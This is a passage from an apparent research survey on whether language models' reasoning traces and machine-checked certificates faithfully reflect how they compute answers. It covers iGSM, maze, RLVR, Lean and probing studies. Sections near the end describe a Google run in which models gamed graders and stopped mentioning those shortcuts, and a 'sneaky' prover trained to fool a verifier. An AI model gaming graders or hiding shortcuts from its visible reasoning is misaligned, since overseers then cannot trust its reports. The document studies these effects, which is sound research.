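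Research on another arithmetic task suggests why a network might avoid Euclid's algorithm when it has to answer immediately. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) describes small transformers that learned to jump ahead in the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds 1. They learned one class of inputs at a time, much like Charton's models. The main difficulty seemed to be working out how many times to repeat each loop, rather than doing the arithmetic. Euclid's algorithm also repeats a step a variable number of times, and a model that answers first would have to finish every repetition before writing its first token.

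The self-proving models therefore seem more likely to get their answers from a sieve than from Euclid's algorithm, but this is a guess. If it is right, the annotated model finds the GCD with a sieve and then writes out the steps of Euclid's algorithm, so its trace is valid but unfaithful to how it computed the answer.

Wrong answers could help test this. The GCD of 1,001 and 1,012 is 11. Suppose a model that has not learned to recognize divisibility by 11 answers 1, then gives the coefficients −1 and 1. The checker rejects the output because −1 × 1,001 + 1 × 1,012 is 11, not 1, but the coefficients are right for the true GCD. Many such failures would suggest that the model computes its answer and the coefficients independently of each other.

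### The missing look inside

No published study appears to have probed the activations of models trained to output Bézout coefficients. The nearest work, Belay's *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), concerns models that give only answers. Belay trained three small transformers on a short chain of additions and a multiplication in modular arithmetic. All three learned the task perfectly, but probes of the one he examined did not find a usable intermediate result. The network may not have needed the intermediate results that the task was built around, because those were remainders after division by 16, while the answer depends only on remainders after division by 8.

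Even a successful probe would leave the main question open. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a transformer that picks out one digit of a number in a given base, such as the 6 in 365. They could read the intermediate results of a textbook formula from its activations. But when they traced how the requested digit position influenced the output, the pathway they found did not carry those results. Similarly, a probe might find Euclid's remainders in a self-proving model's activations before the model answers, even if it found the GCD with a sieve.

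To settle this, researchers would need to intervene on those remainders in models trained with and without certificates. This would not take many resources, since Amit and colleagues have released their code, data and models.

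## Models trained on step-by-step traces that a program can check

A pair of coefficients describes no steps, so there is little to compare with the model's computation. A trace that names every intermediate quantity gives more to compare, and in a few synthetic tasks a program can check each step. One such task is iGSM, which consists of computer-generated school word problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Physics of Language Models* and concluded that models trained on these problems learn to plan their solutions. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM and checked every trace the models wrote, to test how much the traces can support that conclusion.

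### Checking a trace against its problem

One of the problems, reworded, goes like this. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

A correct trace defines one quantity at a time and gives each a letter. All numbers in iGSM are remainders after division by 23, so 21 + 18 is 16. This keeps the arithmetic easy.

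| Quantity | Computation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z = A · m = 21 · 16 = 14 |

The walruses don't matter. The problem doesn't specify how to calculate the last two quantities, so the model has to infer the method from the fact that ilea and salivary glands are organs and manatees live in the marsh.

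The program that generated the problem knows which quantities depend on which, so it can run four checks on a trace:

- The trace defines every quantity before using it. Computing m before Q would fail.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes. Writing m = A + w would fail, even though A and Q are both 21.
- The arithmetic is right. Writing 21 · 16 = 15 would fail.
- The last step defines the quantity in the question. Stopping at m would fail.

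A trace that passes all four checks is valid, but its answer can still be wrong, because the second check covers which quantities a step uses, not how the step combines them. In one valid trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile, so it answered 22 instead of 20. The checks are therefore not sound in the way the GCD checker is.

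Puduppully and colleagues trained transformers with 124 million weights from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations. (The manatee problem takes five.) They tested each model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths, up to 23 operations. The models write the trace before the answer.

The models learned by imitating example traces, and their own traces were checked only after training. They weren't rewarded for valid traces, and no answers were withheld because their traces failed, so the results don't show what requiring valid traces would do. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they measured validity, not faithfulness.

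### Correct answers with invalid traces

The main model learned only from valid traces without unneeded steps. On problems with 15 operations, it got 98.8% of answers right, and only 0.5% of those correct answers had invalid traces. It did worse on problems longer than any in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 83.3% at 20 operations and 58.0% at 23, while the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose to 7.5% and then 31.6%. Training a model for twice as long made little difference.

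At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. The program can reject 366 of these traces without comparing them with the problem, usually because it cannot parse them. The other 384, about half, fail only when the program compares them with the problem, nearly always because a step uses the wrong quantity.

Most of these mistakes left the answer correct by coincidence. Of the 377 traces in which a step used the wrong quantity, 234 were harmless because the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common because there are only 23 possible values and zeros occur often. The model may have reached its answer through the flawed steps it wrote, in which case the trace is invalid but faithful. The 31.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often traces misrepresent how the model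 reached its answer.

A few traces suggest that the model got a value from somewhere other than the steps it wrote. In one, a step needed the number of organs in a woodpecker, which was 0, but the trace had never calculated it. The model wrote the letter for a different quantity, whose value was 13, but used 0 in the calculation. It may have computed the 0 internally or guessed it because 0 is a very common value.

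The 31.6% also depends on how good the model is. Ye and colleagues reported that their model solved 76.8% of the 23-operation problems with a fully valid trace, compared with 39.7% for the model of Puduppully and colleagues, who followed the same recipe. Even if Ye and colleagues' model answered every other problem correctly, only 23.2% of its correct answers would have invalid traces. We can't tell the actual share from their results, because they counted a solution only if the whole trace was correct.

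By the same counts, if a developer released only the answers with valid traces at 23 operations, about 94% of them would be correct, compared with 58% without this filter. The filter would also discard 750 correct answers, nearly a third of the total.

### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on altered traces, each followed by the correct answer, to find out how much the content of a trace matters. The table gives the percentage of answers the models got right.

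| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and minimal | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% of sentences shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
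| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces was given each problem with a different problem's trace. It still answered 82% of problems of the usual lengths correctly, though none of its traces was valid. For a question about the bones of a shark, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, and then gave the correct answer, 11. For a question about the animals in a newt enclosure, it wrote nearly the same three steps and correctly answered 7.

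The steps contain nothing about sharks or newts, so the model must have computed the answers directly from the problems, through a channel separate from the trace. The trace doesn't seem to have helped in any other way either, because the model that wrote no trace did slightly better.

The 82% is high mostly because many of the test problems are short. The swapped-trace model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. It scored about 17% on longer problems, where always answering 0 would score about 15%.

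The same table contains the best evidence that written steps can help a model compute the answer. On problems with 15 operations, training on valid traces raises accuracy from 25% to 99%. This fits the argument from depth, since longer problems may need more steps than one pass allows. The study did not test the trace-trained model without a trace, so we don't know whether the training also changed what the model computes when it writes no steps.

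Shuffling is a milder change. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace into a single block. The models learned to write such a block, followed by normal sentences. The program can't parse the block, so none of these traces is valid.

Shuffling 10% of the sentences hardly changed accuracy, even on the longest problems. A tenth of a trace is only a sentence or two, and the first sentence always defines a quantity that depends on no other, so the shuffle disrupts little.

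The result for 30% is more informative because at 15 operations this model got 75% right, three times as many as the model without traces, so the invalid text must be useful to it. Some examples suggest that the model uses this scrambled block to store intermediate results, which the checker cannot use. In one trace, the first readable step uses the value 13, which is correct and appears in the block but not in the problem. In another, the model used a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, which led to a wrong answer. Confirming that the block stores results would require changing a number in it and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

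A checker can't distinguish an invalid trace that is essential to the answer, as with the 30% model, from one that is irrelevant to it, as with the swapped-trace model.

### Minimal traces as evidence of planning

Ye and colleagues noticed that their models almost never computed quantities that weren't needed to answer the question. In the manatee problem, such a model would leave out the walruses. The researchers argue that the model must therefore work out what the question requires before it writes the first step. A person would typically do that by working backwards from the question on scratch paper.

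They also had evidence against memorization. Even if problems that differ only in numbers and names are counted as the same, the longer training problems have at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far more than the network could store. The test problems used patterns that never occurred in training, and many were longer than any training problem. This is strong evidence that the models learned a general procedure, but it doesn't identify the procedure or show that it involves a plan.

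Puduppully and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the model's traces are short because all its training traces were short. They trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the main model. In 38% of the problems, every quantity was needed, so even a trace that computed everything was minimal. The model evidently has no bias toward short solutions beyond what it learns from its training traces.

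This doesn't settle whether the main model plans, because a model imitating minimal traces on a new problem still has to tell the needed quantities from the others. Another result is also hard to explain by pure imitation. When only 10% of the training traces were deliberately minimal, a model that reproduced that mix would have written about 44% minimal traces at 15 operations, but the actual figure was 74%. Some of this difference may arise because the software always picks the most probable token, which can turn a slight preference into a consistent one.

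A stronger objection is that every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, the one that nothing else depends on. In the manatee problem, that is the number of organs per salt marsh. A model could therefore ignore the question, compute towards the end of the chain, and still appear to select exactly the quantities needed to answer it.

Puduppully and colleagues tested whether a model uses the question to choose its steps or works toward the end of the chain. They kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. If the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands, the two steps about organs would be unnecessary, so only a model that works toward the end of the chain should include them.

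On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose trace contained unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version of iGSM with many more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded steps computed quantities on the chain to the original question, although those made up only 18% to 28% of the unneeded quantities available. Some of the apparent selection is therefore a habit learned from how the training questions were posed.

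But most of the traces for re-asked questions had no unneeded steps. In the standard version, the model answered 86.9% of these questions correctly, and 96.3% of those correct answers came with a minimal trace, so 84% of all the re-asked questions got both. A model that always worked toward the end of the chain would have failed most of them, so this model's steps must largely depend on the question.

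Ye and colleagues had run the same kind of test and found an average of about 0.5 unneeded quantities per solution on their longest problems, which they interpreted as occasional planning errors. The two groups disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself. The results from the re-asked questions show that a minimal trace alone is weak evidence of planning, because the usual test cannot distinguish planning from the shortcut. They don't show that the models fail to plan.

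### What the probes add

Besides examining the traces, Ye and colleagues trained probes to read the model's activations after the question and before the first written step. They added a quantity's name to the end of the text and trained the probe to predict whether the answer depended on that quantity. This required a simple classifier and a small adjustment to the network's input layer. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a network with random weights, where it worked much less well.

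The probe was correct for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in problems with 23. Other probes could identify which quantities depended on which before the model was given a question, and which quantities it could compute next.

The link between the probe's mistakes and the model's is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. When a model added an unneeded quantity to its solution of a re-asked problem, the probe had often classified that quantity as needed before the model wrote anything. This happened in 51% to 68% of cases in the medium-difficulty set with the question at the end. A plan that exists before the trace and shapes it would produce this pattern. Puduppully and colleagues did not probe their models, so they have no direct reply to this evidence.

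But their point about the end of the chain does apply to the probes. A probe trained on the usual problems could learn to detect whether a quantity leads to the end of the chain, and on those problems it would always be right. For problems with 15 operations, accuracy drops from 99.8% to 93.4% when the question changes, as we would expect if the probe relies partly on detecting this.

The probes also don't test whether the model has the answer before it writes the trace, which is the most important question for faithfulness. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to read the values of quantities, but the correct output was "unknown" for any quantity the trace had not yet computed. This probe therefore can't reveal an answer that the model worked out early. The results support the claim that the model plans which steps to write, but it may still get the values from the steps themselves.

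In a second *Physics of Language Models* paper (2024), Ye and colleagues looked at the moment when a model has just named a quantity that it can't yet compute. In about 60% of these cases, the probe correctly indicated that the quantity wasn't ready, which they describe as the model being "regretful". In the earlier paper, they had used the same kind of measurement to argue that mistakes come from errors in the model's internal state. That explanation fits the remaining 40%, so both findings can be true of different mistakes.

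They then used the probe with software that deleted the last sentence whenever the probe signaled a mistake and had the model write it again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy improved, which confirms that the activations contain useful information about errors, but it was the external software that acted on it.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a case where a model does not seem to use information that a probe can read from it. They trained a model with 3 million weights on a number game. For example, the player has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. A trace may show 6 · 75 = 450, then a step back, then the solution, 10 · 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can check at every point whether the target can still be reached.

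By the end of a trace, probes given one successful and one failed attempt would rank the successful one higher about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then pushed the model's activations in the direction that the probes associated with success, trying many positions in the trace and parts of the network. They also tried two other ways of finding a direction. None of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning. The model may still use the information in a form that this method can't reach. Nobody has reported a comparable test of the planning information in iGSM models.

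### Search traces in mazes

Before the iGSM study, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar experiment with mazes. Models with about 380 million weights had to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, each scored by the distance traveled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. It repeatedly takes the lowest-scoring cell, marks it closed, and adds its neighbors to the list. The trace records every addition and closure. To check a trace, a program replays these operations and confirms that each is legal and that they lead to the path the model gave.

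One model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type it was trained on, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with valid traces. A model trained on traces from other mazes solved 83.3%, but none of its traces were valid. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. On a second type of maze, the model trained on mismatched traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

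These results seem to conflict with iGSM, where mismatched traces were no better than none. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than what the traces mean, since they found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it. Puduppully and colleagues propose that the results differ because of the tasks. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on the same grid, while a longer word problem needs more operations in sequence.

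The weak result for paths alone may also be due more to the training than to the task. An existing model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned by Valmeekam and colleagues, solved 99.7% of the familiar mazes without any trace. On one unfamiliar type, it solved 78.2% without traces, 76.6% with mismatched traces and 99.3% with correct ones. As in iGSM, only traces that belonged to the problem helped on this type. The model's earlier training may have included mazes, so this comparison is imperfect too.

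The small models do not appear to have learned the algorithm whose traces they imitate. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes with A* traces of at most 3,500 tokens. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only about half of those correct paths had valid traces. In a related test, a model trained on mazes solved 5 of 100 trivial grids with no maze between the start and the goal.

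The maze checker also found that in about 8% of outputs from the model trained on the first type of maze, the trace followed all the rules of A* but the model then gave a different path from the one the trace led to. This bears more directly on faithfulness because the model can't simply have read those answers off the trace. However, a slip in copying from a very long text could produce the same mismatch.

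Valmeekam and colleagues then continued the training with a reward for correct paths, regardless of the trace. Both models trained on correct traces became more accurate. The model trained on the first type of maze produced traces that were about as valid as before. The other model's accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

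## What different rewards do to the link between reasoning and answer

The maze models' final round of training rewarded only correct paths, and one of the models ended up with far fewer valid traces. Developers routinely train reasoning models in a similar way, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program compares the model's answer with the known correct answer and ignores everything the model wrote before it. RLVF, the similarly named method of Amit and colleagues, instead rewards an output only if a checker accepts its certificate.

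In a common version, the model writes several outputs for each question and the program scores them, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in outputs that scored above average more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. If two of eight outputs end in the right answer, training reinforces every step in those two, including steps that had no effect on the answer.

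The reward therefore consistently shapes a trace only where the trace affects the answer. If a model can answer without its trace, the trace can become almost anything without lowering the reward.

### Two scores for a trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small open models with RLVR and scored their traces before and after training. The traces are ordinary written reasoning, which no program checks.

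One score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's answer depends on having the whole trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to the answer it reached with the full trace, and p_T the probability it gives to that answer after all T tokens. The score is the average gap between the two:

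CIR = (1/T) · [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and q it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). It is 0 if p and q are equal, and 1 if one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the final answer after each one is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. JS(0.1, 0.9) is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, so

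CIR = (0.531 + 0.531 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.27.

If the model had given its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token on, the score would be 0, because the probability would have been the same at the start of the trace as at the end.

The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word, then give what is left, t′, to a second language model, GPT-4o-mini. This verifier works out an answer ŷ twice, once with the question q and once without it:

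SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues call this score permissive because a trace can leave out steps and still get a 1. A clear derivation of a wrong answer can also get a 1, since the formula only compares the verifier's two answers with each other. A low score is more informative because it means the trace is too vague to follow without the question.

### Forty tasks

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an older model with 3 billion weights, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. They used 20,000 examples of each task.

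Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short hardly changed the answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that on tasks where this score is close to 0, the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to write. Larger and smaller Qwen models and a Llama model also ended with low scores on many tasks, but sufficiency generally rose in the largest model, which has 7 billion weights.

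Some traces stopped containing any reasoning. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells, the Llama model learned to write "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. Qwen2.5-3B wrote that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell.

The exception was tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, on which both scores also reliably rose. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point threshold is probably not sharp. In an extra experiment on hard competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

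Higher scores don't make the traces valid. One of the competition problems asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated the area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The correct answer may be a coincidence, or the model may have reached 4.5 early and then produced a triangle to match. The score for this trace would help distinguish the two, since it would be close to 0 if the model had the answer early, but the published scores are averages.

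Yu and colleagues tested whether the models needed their traces by repeating the training with only one change, an instruction to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than the ones that didn't. They were 18 points more accurate on tasks where either score had ended high.

The argument from depth predicts this pattern. When one pass through the network is enough, RLVR improves the answer but not the trace, whereas on harder problems the model can earn the reward only by using the trace. The comparison also comes close to the missing experiment with matched models, since the two versions differ only in whether they write a justification. But the justification is free text, and the researchers compared accuracy, not activations, so two models with equal accuracy may still compute their answers differently.

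### Two repairs

A little imitation training before RLVR prevented the collapse. Yu and colleagues had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write worked solutions for eight tasks on which both scores had ended near 0. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers, then ran RLVR as before.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
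|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose with the worked solutions, reaching roughly 50% to 63%, compared with a plateau of about 30% without them. The gains were larger for larger sets.

The other repair needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

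reward = score for the answer + β · CIR,

or the same with SR and a weight α. With either weight set to 1, both scores rose, whichever one the researchers had rewarded, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so they also computed a stricter version that deletes any restatement of the question. It rose as well.

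The rewarded traces contain more concrete steps and calculations, though some are nonsense. One task is to count the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model rewarded for causal importance listed dozens of unexplained three-digit numbers and answered 557. A model rewarded for sufficiency worked out that two possible patterns each need ten swaps, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Both answers may have come from the written steps, which would make the traces faithful but invalid.

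### Later commitment or a different route

A higher CIR score could mean that the model now gets its answer from the trace, or only that it settles on the answer later. In the four-token example, if the probability stays at 0.1 for three tokens and jumps to 0.9 on the last, the score rises from 0.27 to 0.40, even though the jump is the same size and only comes one token later. The score can also fall without the model relying any less on the trace. If the model in the original example spends four more tokens double-checking its answer, with the probability constant at 0.9, its score halves to 0.13.

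Rotating a matrix is one of the tasks that the repairs improved. With the answer-only reward, the model writes in its trace that rotating a matrix by 810 degrees is the same as rotating it by 90, and describes how to do that without writing out any of the matrix's numbers. With the extra reward for causal importance, it writes out the original matrix and then the rotated one, which is the answer. It may still do the whole rotation in one pass, but while writing the last line of the trace, and then copy the result into the answer. If it gets worse at rotating the matrix while writing the answer, cutting off that last line will lower the probability of the right answer, and the causal importance score will rise even though the method hasn't changed.

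Cutting a trace short also removes tokens, and extra tokens can help a model whatever they contain. In one experiment, for example, a list of numbers helped GPT-6 Astra. Changing single steps of the trace instead of removing its end would test more directly whether the content matters.

The gains in accuracy are better evidence of a change in computation than the scores are. A model that goes from 30% to 60% after a few hundred worked solutions can do something it couldn't do before, and the obvious explanation is that it now works through the steps. The extra rewards brought no such gain. On those tasks, the model may have reached its answer by a different route, or it may only have delayed the answer. The results fit both explanations equally well, and Yu and colleagues can't tell them apart because they measured only output probabilities and a second model's guesses.

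### Rewarding solutions that convince a verifier

An earlier line of work rewarded the justification itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways in the same output, and later its solutions were largely unintelligible. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

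To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between this model, the prover, and a much smaller verifier, typically with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to get high scores from the verifier. In half of its attempts it has a "helpful" role, with a reward for solutions that are convincing and correct. In the other half it has a "sneaky" role, with a reward for solutions that are convincing and wrong.

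The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people found its solutions easier to judge. It remained less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

The extra rewards for CIR and SR caused no such loss of accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues' models often didn't need their traces, so tidying them up did no harm, whereas the OpenAI model may have gained accuracy from the repeated attempts that made its solutions hard to read.

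The verifier in this game is a neural network, so a prover can exploit its errors in ways that would fail against a sound checker. To test this, the researchers trained new provers whose only reward was the verifier's score. Until the fourth round, provers trained against verifiers a thousandth of their size could still score well with fewer than 20% of their answers correct.

Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and they measured accuracy, verifier scores and human judgments rather than activations. They don't claim that a legible solution reveals how the model found its answer. To avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with training for legibility, they suggest separating the model's reasoning from its proof of correctness, so that the model can reason in whatever way works best and then write a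 clean proof for the reader. That would probably restore the accuracy, but it would also encourage the model to reach its answer through a separate channel, since it would no longer need the proof to find the answer.

### Rewarding single steps in Lean

Lean can replace the fallible verifier. A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, which are commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Lean reports which tactics fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used these reports to reward individual steps as well as whole proofs.

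In a proof that passes, every step scores 1. In a proof that fails, steps before the first error score −0.05, and the step with the error and all later ones score −0.1, even if Lean reports no error in the later ones. Kim and Yun reason that anything written after an error builds on an invalid beginning. They then subtract the share of attempts at the same theorem that passed from each step's score. If one attempt in four passes, each of its steps gets 0.75, while steps in the other attempts get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from there on. The first token of each step, normally the name of the tactic, receives this amount in addition to the usual reward for the whole proof.

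The table gives the percentage of theorems that STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion weights, proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F consists mainly of competition problems and ProofNet of undergraduate exercises.

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proofs only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Single steps only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

The step rewards helped on the competition problems and made no difference on the exercises. With 32 attempts instead of 64, combining step and whole-proof rewards was about one point better than whole-proof rewards alone on both sets. These effects are small, given that repeated measurements typically varied by a few tenths of a point.

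A step that Lean accepts is legal but not necessarily useful. The scoring gives a model no reason to pad a failed proof with harmless steps, because those steps still get a negative reward. But in a successful proof, an unnecessary step gets as much credit as an essential one. This doesn't seem to have led the model to pad its proofs, since their average length stayed about the same.

Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof during training, and a limit of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. Kim and Yun suspect that the shorter limits steer the model toward shorter, more standard proofs. If so, a checker's practical restrictions can influence which proofs a model learns to write, even though they are unrelated to correctness.

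In one example, the original model tried to prove the bound x < 45/8 with a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic that automatically searches for proofs of inequalities, and failed. The retrained model's written proof first established some intermediate facts, which the original model had skipped, and then called the same tactic successfully. Kim and Yun counted accepted proofs and didn't examine activations, so it is unknown whether the network also plans differently.

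These results also don't directly test whether an answer depends on its certificate, because the model receives a finished theorem statement and writes only the proof, with no separate answer and no free-form reasoning beforehand. A closer test would use a step-level reward for a model that also has to find an answer.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Rewards can also apply to what a trace mentions, sometimes by mistake. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming the grader instead of solving the task, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

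The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). So the model talked about shortcuts less and, judging by these features, took more of them.

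The 61% refers to how often the model used words related to shortcuts, not to the drop in shortcuts it admitted to. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Admitted shortcuts would have fallen from 89 to 80, and silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. By this rough estimate, the model admitted to nearly as many shortcuts as before, and almost all the additional ones were silent.

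In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, this was one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it only stops mentioning them, it keeps the reward from shortcuts that work. Training can lead to this without the model intending to conceal anything, because among outputs that take a successful shortcut, those that don't mention it score higher and so become more common.

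A model can avoid a penalty on certain words by changing only its text. A sound checker is harder to satisfy this way, because omitting or rewording something does not get a wrong answer accepted. The model therefore needs real ability to pass the checker.

But the checker still grades text, so training against it can remove an accurate account of the model's computation from the trace, much as Google's penalty did. Suppose a model finds GCDs with a sieve like the one Charton described and writes down the divisors it recognized. A checker that accepts only the steps of Euclid's algorithm would reject this trace even when the answer is right. Training could then teach the model to keep finding answers with the sieve and write Euclid's steps afterward.

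Google responds by not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who wants certificates could do the same by letting the model reason freely and grading only the certificate that follows, much as Kirchner and colleagues suggested. The reasoning would then be more likely to remain an accurate account of how the model got its answer.

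## Reading the answer from activations before the justification is written

To estimate when a model settles on its answer, Yu and colleagues cut off its text and made it answer early. Researchers can instead use a probe to look for the answer in the activations, even before the model has written anything. If the answer is already there, the text that follows may play no part in reaching it. So far researchers have tried this on ordinary written reasoning, but not on machine-checked certificates.

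### How to build a probe and test it

The activation at one layer and one token is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions, and a researcher records one activation for each, just before the model starts to write. The simplest probe averages the activations that preceded a "yes" and subtracts the average of those that preceded a "no":

w = μ_yes − μ_no

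This difference of means, w, is a direction in activation space. The further a new activation lies along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". A linear probe also uses a direction, but finds it by adjusting weights to separate the training examples as well as possible.

Researchers then test the probe on new questions and usually report its AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

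A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, warns that a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, a control task in which researchers assign random labels to words and test whether the same kind of probe can learn those too. Another safeguard is to compare the probe with a baseline that doesn't use activations. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe scored 2% on one test, while a baseline that used only seven features of the input text and the model's observed choice scored 19.5%.

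Klein (2026) proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that even a perfect AUC doesn't establish what a probe measures. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. The scores T and T + 0.5·N both have an AUC of 1, because the second is at least 1 when a review praises the service and at most 0.5 when it doesn't. But only the second changes when the comments about the food are rewritten. When real probes of one model were trained on reviews where the two opinions usually agreed, rewriting the food comments moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. These probes were all about equally accurate. Training on reviews where the opinions were unrelated removed most of the effect.

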